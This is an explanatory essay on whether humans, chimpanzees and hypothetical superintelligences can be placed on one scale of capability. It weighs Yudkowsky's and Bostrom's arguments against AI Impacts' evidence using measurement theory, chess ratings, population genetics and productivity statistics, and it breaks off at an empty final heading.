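# Comparing the scale of minds: humans, great apes and hypothetical superintelligences on a single ordering of capability

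## What it means to put minds on one scale

Writers on intelligence often place minds on a line, with animals low, people higher and imagined machines above people. Positions on such a line can mean several different things, so writers need to settle what the line measures before they can argue about where each mind belongs.

The best-known recent version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, who published it in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He drew a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein marked in that order near the left end. The two humans are almost side by side, the chimpanzee is well to their left, and the line continues far to the right with nothing marked on it. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the everyday scale, which runs only from the village idiot to Einstein, and with a scale he thought some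 academics imagined, where mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, professor, "transhuman" and Einstein are evenly spaced. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

The drawing raises three questions. Is there one line at all, on which any two minds have a place relative to each other? If there is, how does the gap between the chimpanzee and the least capable human compare with the gap between that human and Einstein? And how far does the line run on above Einstein? Hofstadter's complaint was about the spacing, and he could make it without doubting the line. (The human range, from here on, means the span of capability from the least to the most capable adults without brain injury, which is a tamer thing than "village idiot" suggests.)

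### Order without distance

When we call Einstein smarter than a chimpanzee, we claim only that he ranks higher. An ordering of minds is total if, for any two minds, one ranks above the other or they tie. Heights can be ordered this way, but minds may not be, because a mind does many things.

Suppose three minds take two tests. A scores 9 and 4, B scores 6 and 8, and C scores 5 and 3. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. A and B both dominate C, because each beats it on both tests. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each scores higher on one test. An order that leaves such pairs unranked is called a partial order.

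Adding up the scores puts A and B in order, but the order depends on the weights. With equal weights, B leads by 14 to 13. If the first test counts double, A leads by 22 to 20. C comes last under any positive weights because A and B both dominate it. More tests can't make A or B dominate the other, since each has already won at least one, but they can end an existing dominance, since one that holds on ten tests may fail on the eleventh.

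Neither kind of order contains distances. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), classifies scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard examples. Mohs hardness, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10, is an ordinal scale, so any change to the numbers that keeps the minerals in the same order loses no information. Celsius is an interval scale, so differences between temperatures can be compared too. Equal differences stay equal when every reading is multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But the zero is a convention, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. Saying that one quantity is twice another requires a ratio scale, such as kelvin, metres or kilograms.

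An ordinal scale records only the order of the four marks. Numbering the mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein 1, 2, 3, 4 therefore gives the same information as numbering them 1, 10, 99, 100 or 1, 2, 3, 100. The first set has the even spacing that Yudkowsky was mocking, the second looks like his own chart, and the third puts Einstein far above the others, where Hofstadter wanted him.

An interval scale fixes the relative sizes of gaps, which an order alone does not. If C, V and E are the positions of the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein, the claim that the human gap is small means that the ratio (E − V)/(V − C) is well below one. Replacing every position x by ax + b, with a positive, leaves this ratio unchanged, because b cancels in the subtractions and a cancels in the division. Replacing x by an arbitrary increasing function preserves the order but can make the ratio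 any positive number. Showing who is smarter than whom needs only an order, so it doesn't establish that the gap is small, which requires an interval scale.

*Basic Measurement Theory* rightly insists that whether a given scale is an interval scale has a definite answer, which does not depend on the experimenter's whims. Constructing such a scale is easy for length, because we can lay rods end to end and count them, but harder for other attributes. The physicist Norman Campbell objected to numerical scales of sensation because nobody can join two sensations in that way, and the same objection applies to minds. But in 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that if the joint effect of two attributes on a third follows certain patterns, it can fix intervals for both without any joining. The arithmetic of the ratio above does not depend on Stevens's categories. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval,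 and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, by the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, may therefore be right that users of those categories ignore decades of criticism and of progress in data analysis without affecting that arithmetic.

### A scale that does measure distances

Chess players have such a scale. Arpad Elo, who devised it, told Badger Chess (1982) that he kept the general look of an older American rating scale so as not to confuse people, but "gave meaning to the differences". The meaning is a forecast. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then the player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

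1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 0.64 points per game, and one rated 400 points above should score about 0.91. At a gap of 2,000 points, the expected score is 0.99999, so the weaker player should score about one point in 100,000 games. A 2,000-point gap is roughly the human range in chess. The research group AI Impacts, in *The range of human intelligence*, puts beginners at around 800 and the world champion at 2,800, and calls this a conservative span.

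The formula makes rating differences add up. Each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so each 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.16. If Anna is 200 points above Boris and Boris is 200 above Clara, Anna's odds against Clara should be 3.16 times 3.16, or ten to one, which is what the formula gives for 400 points. The results of real games can contradict this prediction, so the equal spacing is an empirical claim.

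Milvang's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2024) recalls his analysis of 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014, in which results did not match the official table of expected scores used by FIDE, the international chess federation. In March 2024 FIDE compressed its ratings to correct the mismatch. The problem was mostly below 2000, according to *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), course notes by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan at the University at Buffalo. FIDE therefore compressed the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000, so that a player rated 1500 moved to 1700 and one rated 1900 moved to 1940. Every 100-point gap in that range shrank to 60 points, but the players stayed in the same order.

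A rating of 2,800 is not "twice" 1,400, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. If 1,000 were added to every rating, the two players would stand at 3,800 and 2,400. The ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.6, but every forecast would stay the same, and the weaker player would still expect about three points in 10,000 games. FIDE (2023) describes the scale as "an arbitrary one". *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of programs playing the board game Hex, sets perfect play at zero and gives every weaker player a negative rating, so it would make no sense to read a ratio of two of its ratings as how many times better one player is than another.

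Long distances on this scale are sums of short gaps between players who do meet. No one has measured the 2,000 points between a beginner and a world champion directly by having them play 100,000 games, and the FIDE table rounds the stronger player's expected score to certainty for any gap above 735 points. The distance between people and chimpanzees can't be built up from short gaps in this way, because the creatures with intermediate abilities are extinct.

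Elo ratings can misorder players even when a consistent order exists. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games that are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) but in which the distances between players don't add up. Suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. One Elo rating per player can't reproduce all three results. A beats both opponents, but if all pairs play equally often, B has the higher total score, 1.40 against 1.10, and Elo's method rates B above A.

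In some games, the options can't be ranked from best to worst. Rock-paper-scissors is a cycle in which each choice beats one rival and loses to the other, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of similar cycles in human chess results. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes the pattern across real games as a spinning top, with many cycles at middling skill, few among weak players and fewer still among the strongest. A ranking could therefore be reliable between a novice and a master but break down among club players.

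In his University at Buffalo notes, Regan measured the quality of chess play by how often players chose the move a strong chess program ranked first, and by the average size of their errors. In games from 2010 to 2019, average error plotted against rating formed a straight line, while the match rate formed a curve. After the 2024 correction, the match rate formed a straight line and average error curved below 1800. Regan suspects a problem with his error formula, but these two sensible measures of one skill in one game still give different results for which steps in skill are equal.

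For chess alone, ratings put numbers on part of Yudkowsky's chart, though they don't cover chimpanzees. The best programs rate above 3,600, some 800 points above the human champion, while about 2,000 points separate a beginner from the champion. Human and machine ratings are only loosely comparable because the two groups seldom play each other.

### Distance in what?

Even if someone produced an interval scale for minds, it would matter what its intervals measured. They could measure performance distance, which is how far apart two minds are in what they achieve on stated tasks. They could also measure design distance, which is how differently two minds are built, for instance in brain anatomy or genes, or development effort, which is the work, time or computation needed to get from one level of capability to another.

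A small difference in design can go with a large difference in performance, as it does among runners. By AI Impacts' figures, the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile about four times as fast, though their bodies have nearly the same design. We can't tell from either difference how many years of training a mediocre runner would need to catch up, or whether any amount would be enough. The opposite is true of a chess program and a grandmaster with equal ratings, who perform equally well but have very different designs.

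Development effort also depends on whether capability is being raised or lowered. AI Impacts points out that breaking one random part can make a machine far worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A small difference in construction that greatly affects performance is therefore poor evidence about how hard the next improvement will be.

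Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* makes a fairly careful claim about design distance: the village idiot and Einstein are close "in the space of brain designs". Scott Alexander makes a broader claim when he restates the chart in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He says that the gap between humans is trivial next to the one between mice and chimpanzees by any objective measure, and his examples include the evolutionary work involved, neuron counts, brain structure and performance on tasks. These measures cover all three kinds of distance, which might agree, but a claim about each would need its own evidence.

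### The positions

When psychologists give many different tests to many people, they find that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A statistical method called factor analysis condenses much of the variation in scores into a single dimension, the general factor. This is an obvious candidate for the line on the chart, but a dimension found among people may not extend to apes or machines.

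The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. This comes close to dominance, so the concept doesn't require a total order of minds. A mind that is better than every human at nearly everything ranks above them on almost any scale, even if there is no fact about how Einstein compares with Mozart.

Yudkowsky's chart reflects the view that differences among humans are small compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees and the room above Einstein. AI Impacts takes the opposing view for performance on tasks people care about, holding that the human range is large relative to the space below it. Others hold that minds have no single ordering, and that the size of a gap can't be determined until someone names the task.

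## The case that human differences are small

Hofstadter objected to Yudkowsky's chart at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference about machine intelligence. Yudkowsky recalls in *My Childhood Role Model* that the objection from Hofstadter, one of his childhood heroes, left him speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read about Jupiter Brains, imaginary computers the size of a planet, when he was twelve, and he expected to find them towards the right end of the line. He also put Deep Thought there, the computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels that deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone has connected its data banks. He admitted that arguing from novels is a fallacy.

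His other reason for drawing such a long line was that human brains are badly suited to science. They evolved for hunting and for arguing over food, and most people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If an important insight takes no more than five minutes, someone awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, far more than anyone actually has.

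Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, noticed that some academics seemed to assume the evenly spaced chart. The "transhuman" on that chart, a being supposed to have outgrown human limits, ranks one step below Einstein. Hofstadter's remark is harder to interpret because Yudkowsky reports only one sentence of it. If Hofstadter was thinking of achievement in physics and Yudkowsky of brain design, both could have been right.

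Bostrom took up the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2013 paper and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. Together, these works contain four arguments, which don't all support the same claim.

### Shared brain anatomy

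The argument of the 2008 essay runs:

1. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.
2. Any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to one design.
3. Much larger differences in design separate every human from a chimpanzee.
4. So the design distance between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from either to a chimpanzee.

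But chimpanzees have those parts too. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky himself writes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with hardly any change in gross anatomy. He and Soares repeat the point in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, and add that people have no special "engineering" module. A list of shared parts therefore can't show that the chimpanzee is further away, so premise 3 needs other support.

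Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary argument for small human differences in his 2013 paper, though for another purpose. Suppose gene B helps only animals that already carry gene A. Selection can't favour B much until A is common. If gene C needs both, selection can't favour it much until both have spread. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes every generation, so complicated machinery can work reliably only if nearly everyone carries the genes for it. The differences among members of one species will therefore mostly be small improvements or faults that don't depend on one another. Humans and chimpanzees stopped interbreeding millions of years ago, so each lineage could evolve machinery that the other lacks.

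Measured roughly by brain size, the differences between people are small compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. By Yudkowsky's figures, a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a brain 25% larger than average is within normal human variation. If a chimpanzee's brain has a size of 1, an average person's is 4 and a large-brained person's is 5. The gap between the two people is then a third of the gap between the average person and the chimpanzee, or about a sixth on a logarithmic scale. But brain size is a poor measure of the range of human ability, since its correlation with measured IQ is only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in IQ.

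The conclusion about design is plausible, but it doesn't carry over to performance. Yudkowsky's usual example of the top of the human range is the mathematician John von Neumann, who did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without a brain twice the size.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that small changes in a brain can have enormous effects, as small changes can in nuclear fission. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces, on average, less than one more, and it grows if each produces more than one. Adding a little uranium can move that average from just below one to just above it. They think something similar happened as our ancestors' brains slowly grew. If that explains the gap between people and chimpanzees, then two people with nearly identical brains might also be on opposite sides of some threshold, and we can't infer from the similarity of their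 brains that they perform nearly alike.

### A few million years

Another argument starts from how long evolution took:

1. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and only a few million more to produce humans.
2. It works too slowly to have added much complicated machinery in those last few million years.
3. So most of the design of the human mind was already in the common ancestor.
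4. Humans nevertheless achieve far more than chimpanzees.
5. So modest additions to that design brought large gains in performance, and we have no evidence that such gains stop at the human level.

Yudkowsky supports premise 2 with standard results from population genetics. A mutation that gives its carriers a fitness advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N. If it does, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do so. Yudkowsky puts a few hundred thousand generations between us and chimpanzees. If we take 300,000, there was time for about 340 such mutations one after another. Many others could spread at the same time, but the mutations behind machinery in which each part depends on the last must spread in sequence.

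The same formulas limit how much the gains can have shrunk over time. A mutation with an advantage of 0.3% would have a 0.6% chance of spreading through the population, and would need 8,750 generations to do it. If improvements to the mind had become that much less useful, they would have more or less stopped evolving. Brain size is also evidence, since the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, but they grew.

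Even if evolution on Earth was lucky, and we are here to notice only because unlucky planets have no observers, the luck probably didn't come in the last few million years. Yudkowsky takes this argument from work by Shulman and Bostrom. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and some a hundred, the few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones. Similarly, the improbable steps in a lucky planet's evolution should be spread fairly evenly over its history, so a period as short as the last few million years is unlikely to contain one.

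Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much a design has changed, though. Yudkowsky thinks that selection on brains almost certainly intensified among our ancestors because they came to compete on cleverness. He allows that the difference in design between *Homo erectus* and us could therefore be significant compared with the difference between a mouse and *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative of ours. And if everyone was trying to mate with whoever seemed smartest, a slight mental advantage could have led to many more offspring, which would hide a decline in the mental gains themselves.

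The argument gives a rough idea of how much evolutionary development took place and, less reliably, of how much the designs of different species differ. It applies only indirectly to differences among humans. People share much more recent ancestors with each other than with chimpanzees, so their designs have had even less time to diverge.

### The first species to manage it

Bostrom's argument is about where our species stands. In one of the passages collected in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he calls us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and says that we filled the niche because we got there first. The reasoning behind this seems to be:

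1. Our ancestors' abilities rose in small steps.
2. Starting a technological civilisation takes some minimum of ability.
3. A species that reaches the minimum starts one soon afterwards, by evolutionary standards.
4. Civilisation then develops much faster than brains evolve.
5. So the first species to start one will still be close to the minimum when it looks around and wonders how clever it is.

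The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, calls human brain power "arguably" the chief limit on the rate at which civilisation has developed. If a lack of ability was the limit, civilisation should have developed soon after our ancestors gained that ability. But perhaps they had the ability early and lacked something else.

Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks early humans lacked culture. They could presumably have learned modern language, science and mathematics, but nobody was around to teach them. People then built up knowledge and tools over thousands of years, sharing what they learned and storing it in books and machines. On this account, a species could have more than the minimum intelligence needed for science long before it developed any.

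Our species had existed for very roughly 200,000 years when farming began, or about 8,000 generations of 25 years. That is enough time for only about nine successive mutations at 875 generations each. A delay of this length doesn't put us far above the minimum, so Bostrom's conclusion still holds. If an earlier species already had enough ability and lacked only culture, the delay was longer and the conclusion is weaker.

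Culture is a stronger objection to the conclusion people want to draw from the argument. If civilisation began because people could learn from one another, then the capacity we have only just enough of may be the capacity for shared learning, and a cleverer individual need not gain much from having more of it. Vinding says that symbolic language and cumulative technology each took us from nothing to something, and that nobody can take that step again. Later physicists, for example, can improve on physics but can't start it from nothing.

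In 2013, Yudkowsky granted that the more of our success we credit to our numbers and to writing, the less we can credit to better brains. But he doubted that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even with devices that copied skills from one brain to another. He also suspected that we are only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge. People can't copy a whole skill, as computers might, or make a thousand copies of Einstein.

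He then considers an objection to his own argument, that going from no sharing to 1% sharing might matter more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand individuals who share a little might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might do worse than a hundred million who share a little. His counterexample is the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, although people had passed the threshold long before. In the end he accepts that our ancestors crossed such thresholds, but he is extremely sceptical that none lie ahead. That seems to me a reasonable reply to anyone who is sure we have reached the top, though it leaves the size of any future gain entirely open.

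The LessWrong post *why do people think humans are stupid* concedes Bostrom's point but denies that it matters. It grants that we may be the dumbest universal learners, but holds that there is no further jump comparable to becoming one. Yudkowsky discusses a similar idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. He replies that some people probably can't understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. This is a good reply, but it relies on a very large difference in performance between two humans.

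Even if Bostrom is right, his argument only ranks our species near the bottom of those able to start a civilisation. It doesn't show how far apart people are in capability, or how many ranks there are above us.

### A scale learned from other people

The remaining argument tries to explain why so many people find the chart wrong:

1. We get our sense of the scale of intelligence from the minds we deal with socially.
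2. All of those minds are human.
3. People who see only a small part of a scale tend to treat it as the whole.
4. So our impression that Einstein is far above the village idiot is poor evidence that he is.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses the small size of human differences to explain why AI seemed to outsiders to make no progress. Their scale of intelligence started at the "village idiot", and AI was always below that point, so they missed its steady progress on a longer scale that runs from a rock through bacteria, spiders, lizards and mice to humans.

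This argument removes one reason to think the human range is wide, but it doesn't show that the range is narrow. People who spend their lives among humans might exaggerate the differences between them, or they might be good at seeing them. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. But an observer's failure to tell two minds apart is little evidence that they are close in ability, as chess shows. A beginner who spent an afternoon playing the world champion and a player rated 2,000 would lose every game and couldn't tell which opponent was stronger. Yet the champion, rated some 800 points higher, should score about 99% against the other player.

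### From close designs to fast progress

People often conclude from Yudkowsky's chart that minds could be vastly more capable than Einstein, and that a machine as capable as the village idiot would soon match him. Either claim could be true without the other. Machines might be able to far surpass Einstein but take a century to get from the village idiot's level to his, or they might pass quickly through the human range and stop just above it.

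Invented scales make it easy to confuse the size of a gap in intelligence with the difficulty of crossing it, because whoever picks the numbers also decides how hard each stretch is. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains a slow takeoff, in which AI passes gradually from below human level to above it, with a made-up scale that puts chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200. Vinding criticises another scale, with chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. If a machine gains points at a steady rate, getting from the village idiot to Einstein takes almost five times as long as getting from the chimpanzee to the village idiot on the FAQ's scale, but a third as long on the one Vinding criticises.

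To get speed out of anatomy, one needs an argument like this:

1. The design distance between the village idiot and Einstein is small.
2. Crossing a small design distance takes little development effort.
3. Developers keep working at the same pace or faster.
4. So a machine would pass quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

Premise 2 is an additional assumption that shared brain parts do not establish. Yudkowsky defended something close to it in 2013. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far less time for the second stretch than for everything before it. He argued that engineers who had built the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest would already have done most of the work, because what separates us from chimpanzees is a small addition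 to those parts.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect engineers to find the same things hard as evolution did. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is no use to an animal, but engineers can picture a whole wheel and build it. He concludes that engineers should find each stretch no harder than evolution found it. This is only an upper limit on the difficulty, so engineers might find the early stretches vastly easier and the last one only slightly easier, in which case the last could take them as long as the others. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but thinks it improbable, because we have no particular evidence for it.

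His prediction also depends on what the engineers build. He says that if a visitor from the future told him the two stretches had taken equally long, he would guess that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, much as chess programs beat people without playing the way people do. This exception is large, because the short distance between two human brains is a much better guide to development effort when engineers are building human brains than when they are building another kind of machine.

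Small differences between people may be a bad guide even for someone building a brain. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander considers a theory that people differ in ability largely because they carry different numbers of slightly harmful mutations. If so, the village idiot would be a human mind with more faults, like AI Impacts' broken machine, and repairing those faults wouldn't show how to improve on Einstein.

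Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, and his case no longer depends on a very fast rise to superintelligence. In the supplement to their book, he and Soares call such a rise "decently likely" but say that their argument needs only for AIs to keep improving until they surpass us. They don't ask for an exact scale either. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, also in the supplement, they imagine a brother who composes better music and a sister who writes better novels, who they agree may be hard to compare. If the sister were better at two thousand things and the brother at one, they think calling them equal would be silly, although she still wouldn't dominate him in the strict sense.

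## The case that human differences are large

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, discusses the argument that because human brains are similar, human abilities fall within a narrow band that AI would cross very quickly. She calls the argument "superficially plausible" but doubts that similar brains imply a narrow range.

AI Impacts agrees that human brains are extremely similar. It claims that the human range is large relative to the space below it when measured by performance. It is much more cautious about making that claim for development effort, because it would expect people to vary a good deal whatever the truth about intelligence.

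Human performance on most tasks extends down to zero. AI Impacts first points to comatose people, who fail at almost everything. Including them sets a lower floor than healthy adults would, but AI Impacts has the impression that people who can't do a task are seldom isolated outliers, and that other people's abilities fill the range between them and the world champion.

### Papers, patents and test scores

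The best figures on the spread of human performance come from *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley 1957). William Shockley, a physicist who later became notorious for his views on eugenics, counted publications and found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or talk. According to AI Impacts' summary, the top researchers within a single laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

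Shockley's counts roughly followed a log-normal distribution, in which most people have low output and a few have an enormous amount. Adding up many independent factors gives a bell curve, and multiplying them gives a log-normal one. An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, explains how Shockley thought the multiplying might happen. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles, which include thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting when a journal demands changes. If the chances of clearing them are p₁ to p₈, output is proportional to

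p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

If a researcher's output depends on the product of their abilities at eight hurdles, someone 50% better than average at each will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average researcher. An advantage of only 63% at each produces a fiftyfold gap. Someone hopeless at one hurdle will publish almost nothing, however good they are at the other seven.

The physicist Clarence Zener (1968) found that a product of fewer factors, about three, fitted Shockley's publication data. With three factors, a fiftyfold gap requires one person to be 3.7 times as good as another at each. Zener (1970) added that each factor has an upper limit, and reported that this model fitted the publication rates of 1,539 clinical chemists, while a log-normal curve did not. However, the shape of such a curve is weak evidence about what produced it. Montroll and Shlesinger (1982), in *On 1/f noise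 and other distributions with long tails*, showed that a task with many independent subtasks produces a log-normal distribution of success, and that a widely spread log-normal distribution can be mistaken for another kind of curve.

Modest ranges in the underlying abilities can therefore produce a huge range in the number of papers people write. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on multiplicative processes, presents this as a problem for anyone who expects small differences in ability to produce small differences in output. People who think the human range is narrow sometimes cite the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with an absolute scale and often found a ratio of only two or three. Multiplying four such abilities, each with a range of 2.7, would give a range of more than fifty. Yudkowsky's side can therefore cite the narrow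 range of each ability without contradicting AI Impacts, which can cite the wide range of their product.

AI Impacts' other figures are weaker evidence. It says that programmers "purportedly" differ tenfold in productivity, but notes that people dispute this. It also mentions a year of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But a zero on such a hard test doesn't mean zero mathematical ability. Adding one easy question worth ten points would have reduced the ratio between the top and bottom scores from infinity to 11 without changing anyone's ability.

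*How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, shows that the size of the differences depends heavily on the kind of work. In many regular jobs, the top tenth of workers produce about a quarter of all output, which is on average three times as much per person as the rest. At the other extreme, about 1% of the founders in a sample from the start-up investor Y Combinator held 80% of the equity, roughly 400 times as much per person as the others. Output is most unequal where the work is complex, where one product can reach any number of customers, and where success attracts more success.

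AI Impacts infers from multipliers like these that the range between mediocrity and genius is many times larger than the range below mediocrity. Suppose a mediocre researcher writes one paper a year and the best writes ten. The gap between them is nine papers, while the mediocre researcher is only one paper above zero. But chimpanzees, mice and most people all score zero on this measure, so it can't show the distance between a chimpanzee and the village idiot. And if we compare ratios instead, as the hurdle model suggests we should, the gap between the best researcher and the mediocre one is a factor of ten, while the gap between the mediocre one and zero is infinite. The inference requires an interval scale, and AI Impacts itself says that no good general measure exists.

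### Training, selection and luck

AI Impacts leaves open how much of this spread is due to ability and how much comes from learning, non-cognitive skills, or separate mental skills that don't correlate with each other.

Sample selection matters too. People who work in a laboratory or enter the Putnam are mostly above average, so the whole population should vary more than these groups do. But 80,000 Hours reports that output is often more unequal among higher performers, with larger differences within the top 1% of scientists than among scientists in general. A ratio from an elite laboratory may therefore not apply to ordinary people.

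Luck can also make results very unequal, as in a lottery where every ticket has the same chance. Scientific careers are not pure chance, but an early success brings money and collaborators, which lead to more papers, and researchers tend to cite work that others have already cited. Two equally able scientists could end up with very different records because one had a good year at the start.

Luck can't explain all of the differences, because some are predictable. 80,000 Hours finds the clearest evidence in science, where high-school scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. It guesses that future output is still very unequal in some important fields, though less so than past output suggests. This evidence doesn't separate ability from training, since Olympiad contestants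 train hard. People who find a subject easy also tend to spend more time on it, so a small initial advantage in ability can turn into a large one in practice.

A reader of Scott Alexander's essay argued that training can explain large differences in ability. An average adult is far better than a newborn baby at Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes, because the adult has learned to see a circle as a circle, not because the adult has a better brain for it. Perhaps Einstein was ahead of the average adult in much the same way, with a few more layers of learned patterns.

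### Tasks that only a genius can do

On internet forums in 2022 and 2023, some people went further than AI Impacts and argued that in mathematics, physics, writing, programming and games, the typical practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. Their more extreme examples were tasks on which most people would do no better than a chimpanzee or an ant, such as inventing general relativity before 1920 or contributing something useful to the great open problems of mathematics.

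Critics replied that the argument from general relativity is circular. We pick out general relativity because hardly anyone could have developed it, so we can't infer from its difficulty how wide the human range is. Similarly, if a high-jump bar is set one centimetre below the world record, the champion will clear it and nearly everyone else will fail, as will every mouse. This would be true even if all other humans could jump to within two centimetres of the record.

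The defenders accepted the objection and fell back on research in general, where they still thought median humans contribute far less than the best. This argument is better, but thresholds are a problem for it too. We don't think of a task as a test of intellect if everyone finds it easy, and we may never think of it at all if nobody can do it. The tasks that impress us therefore tend to have thresholds between the village idiot and Einstein, and people on opposite sides of a threshold will look very far apart.

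Chess avoids this problem because anyone can play it badly, but the forum debaters still disagreed about the size of the gaps between players. Rough ratings are 0 for a hopeless player, 1,000 for a middling one and 2,850 for the champion Magnus Carlsen. In rating points, the upper gap, between Carlsen and the middling player, is 1.85 times the lower gap, between the middling player and the hopeless one. One debater converted the gaps to odds. A gap of 1,000 points gives the stronger player odds of 10^2.5, or about 316 to 1, and a gap of 1,850 points gives about 42,000 to 1, so he concluded that the upper gap was over a hundred times larger.

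His arithmetic is correct, but odds multiply from one gap to the next, so they can't be used as lengths on a line. On the rating scale, the lower gap is 1,000 points, and two gaps of that size above the middling player would reach 3,000, which is higher than Carlsen's rating. The upper gap is longer than the lower one, but by a factor of less than 2 rather than 133. Even that difference may be mostly due to practice, since the median human doesn't play chess.

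### Harmful mutations

If brains are so alike, why do people differ so much in what they can do? AI Impacts' answer is called mutational load.

Every child is born with some new mutations. A random change to a complicated machine usually does nothing or makes it worse, so most of the mutations that affect the brain do some harm. People who carry these mutations leave slightly fewer descendants, so selection gradually removes the mutations from the population. This takes many generations when the harm is small, so harmful mutations accumulate until selection removes them as fast as new ones arise, and their number then stays about level. People's brains differ because each person carries a different set of these mutations.

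Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all children are born with one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain and reduces the carrier's surviving offspring by 1%. Each mutation would then last about 100 generations on average, and the average person would carry about 50 such mutations. The number would vary by chance, with about 95% of people carrying between 36 and 64. If the mutations were ten times as harmful, selection would remove them ten times as fast, and the average person would carry about five.

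The variation among people depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them. It doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so we should expect people to differ whether that is easy or nearly impossible.

This weakens Yudkowsky's side, because a small difference in design no longer implies a small difference in performance or an easy improvement. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of brain-dead people, who often have much the same cognitive architecture as everyone else, though an AI at their level would not be close to the level of a healthy person.

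But it also weakens the case for slow progress. If the village idiot has mostly the same brain design as Einstein but more harmful mutations, engineers may not have to work through the wide gap between them, since machines don't inherit human mutations. A first working design might start high in the human range, or it might have worse faults of its own. AI Impacts therefore bases its expectation of gradual progress on game programs, which took decades to go from weak to top human play, and treats human variation as almost no evidence either way. It suggests that other facts about the brain would be more informative. For instance, if spending more energy on thinking made people much smarter, that would suggest that scaling up a mind brings large gains.

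Mutational load does not easily explain uneven talents. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) describes people who are brilliant in many fields but bad at mathematics. General faults, such as poor connections between brain regions or less efficient neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything. Mutations that damage some parts of the brain more than others might explain the pattern, but researchers would then have to identify those parts.

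### Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two sides

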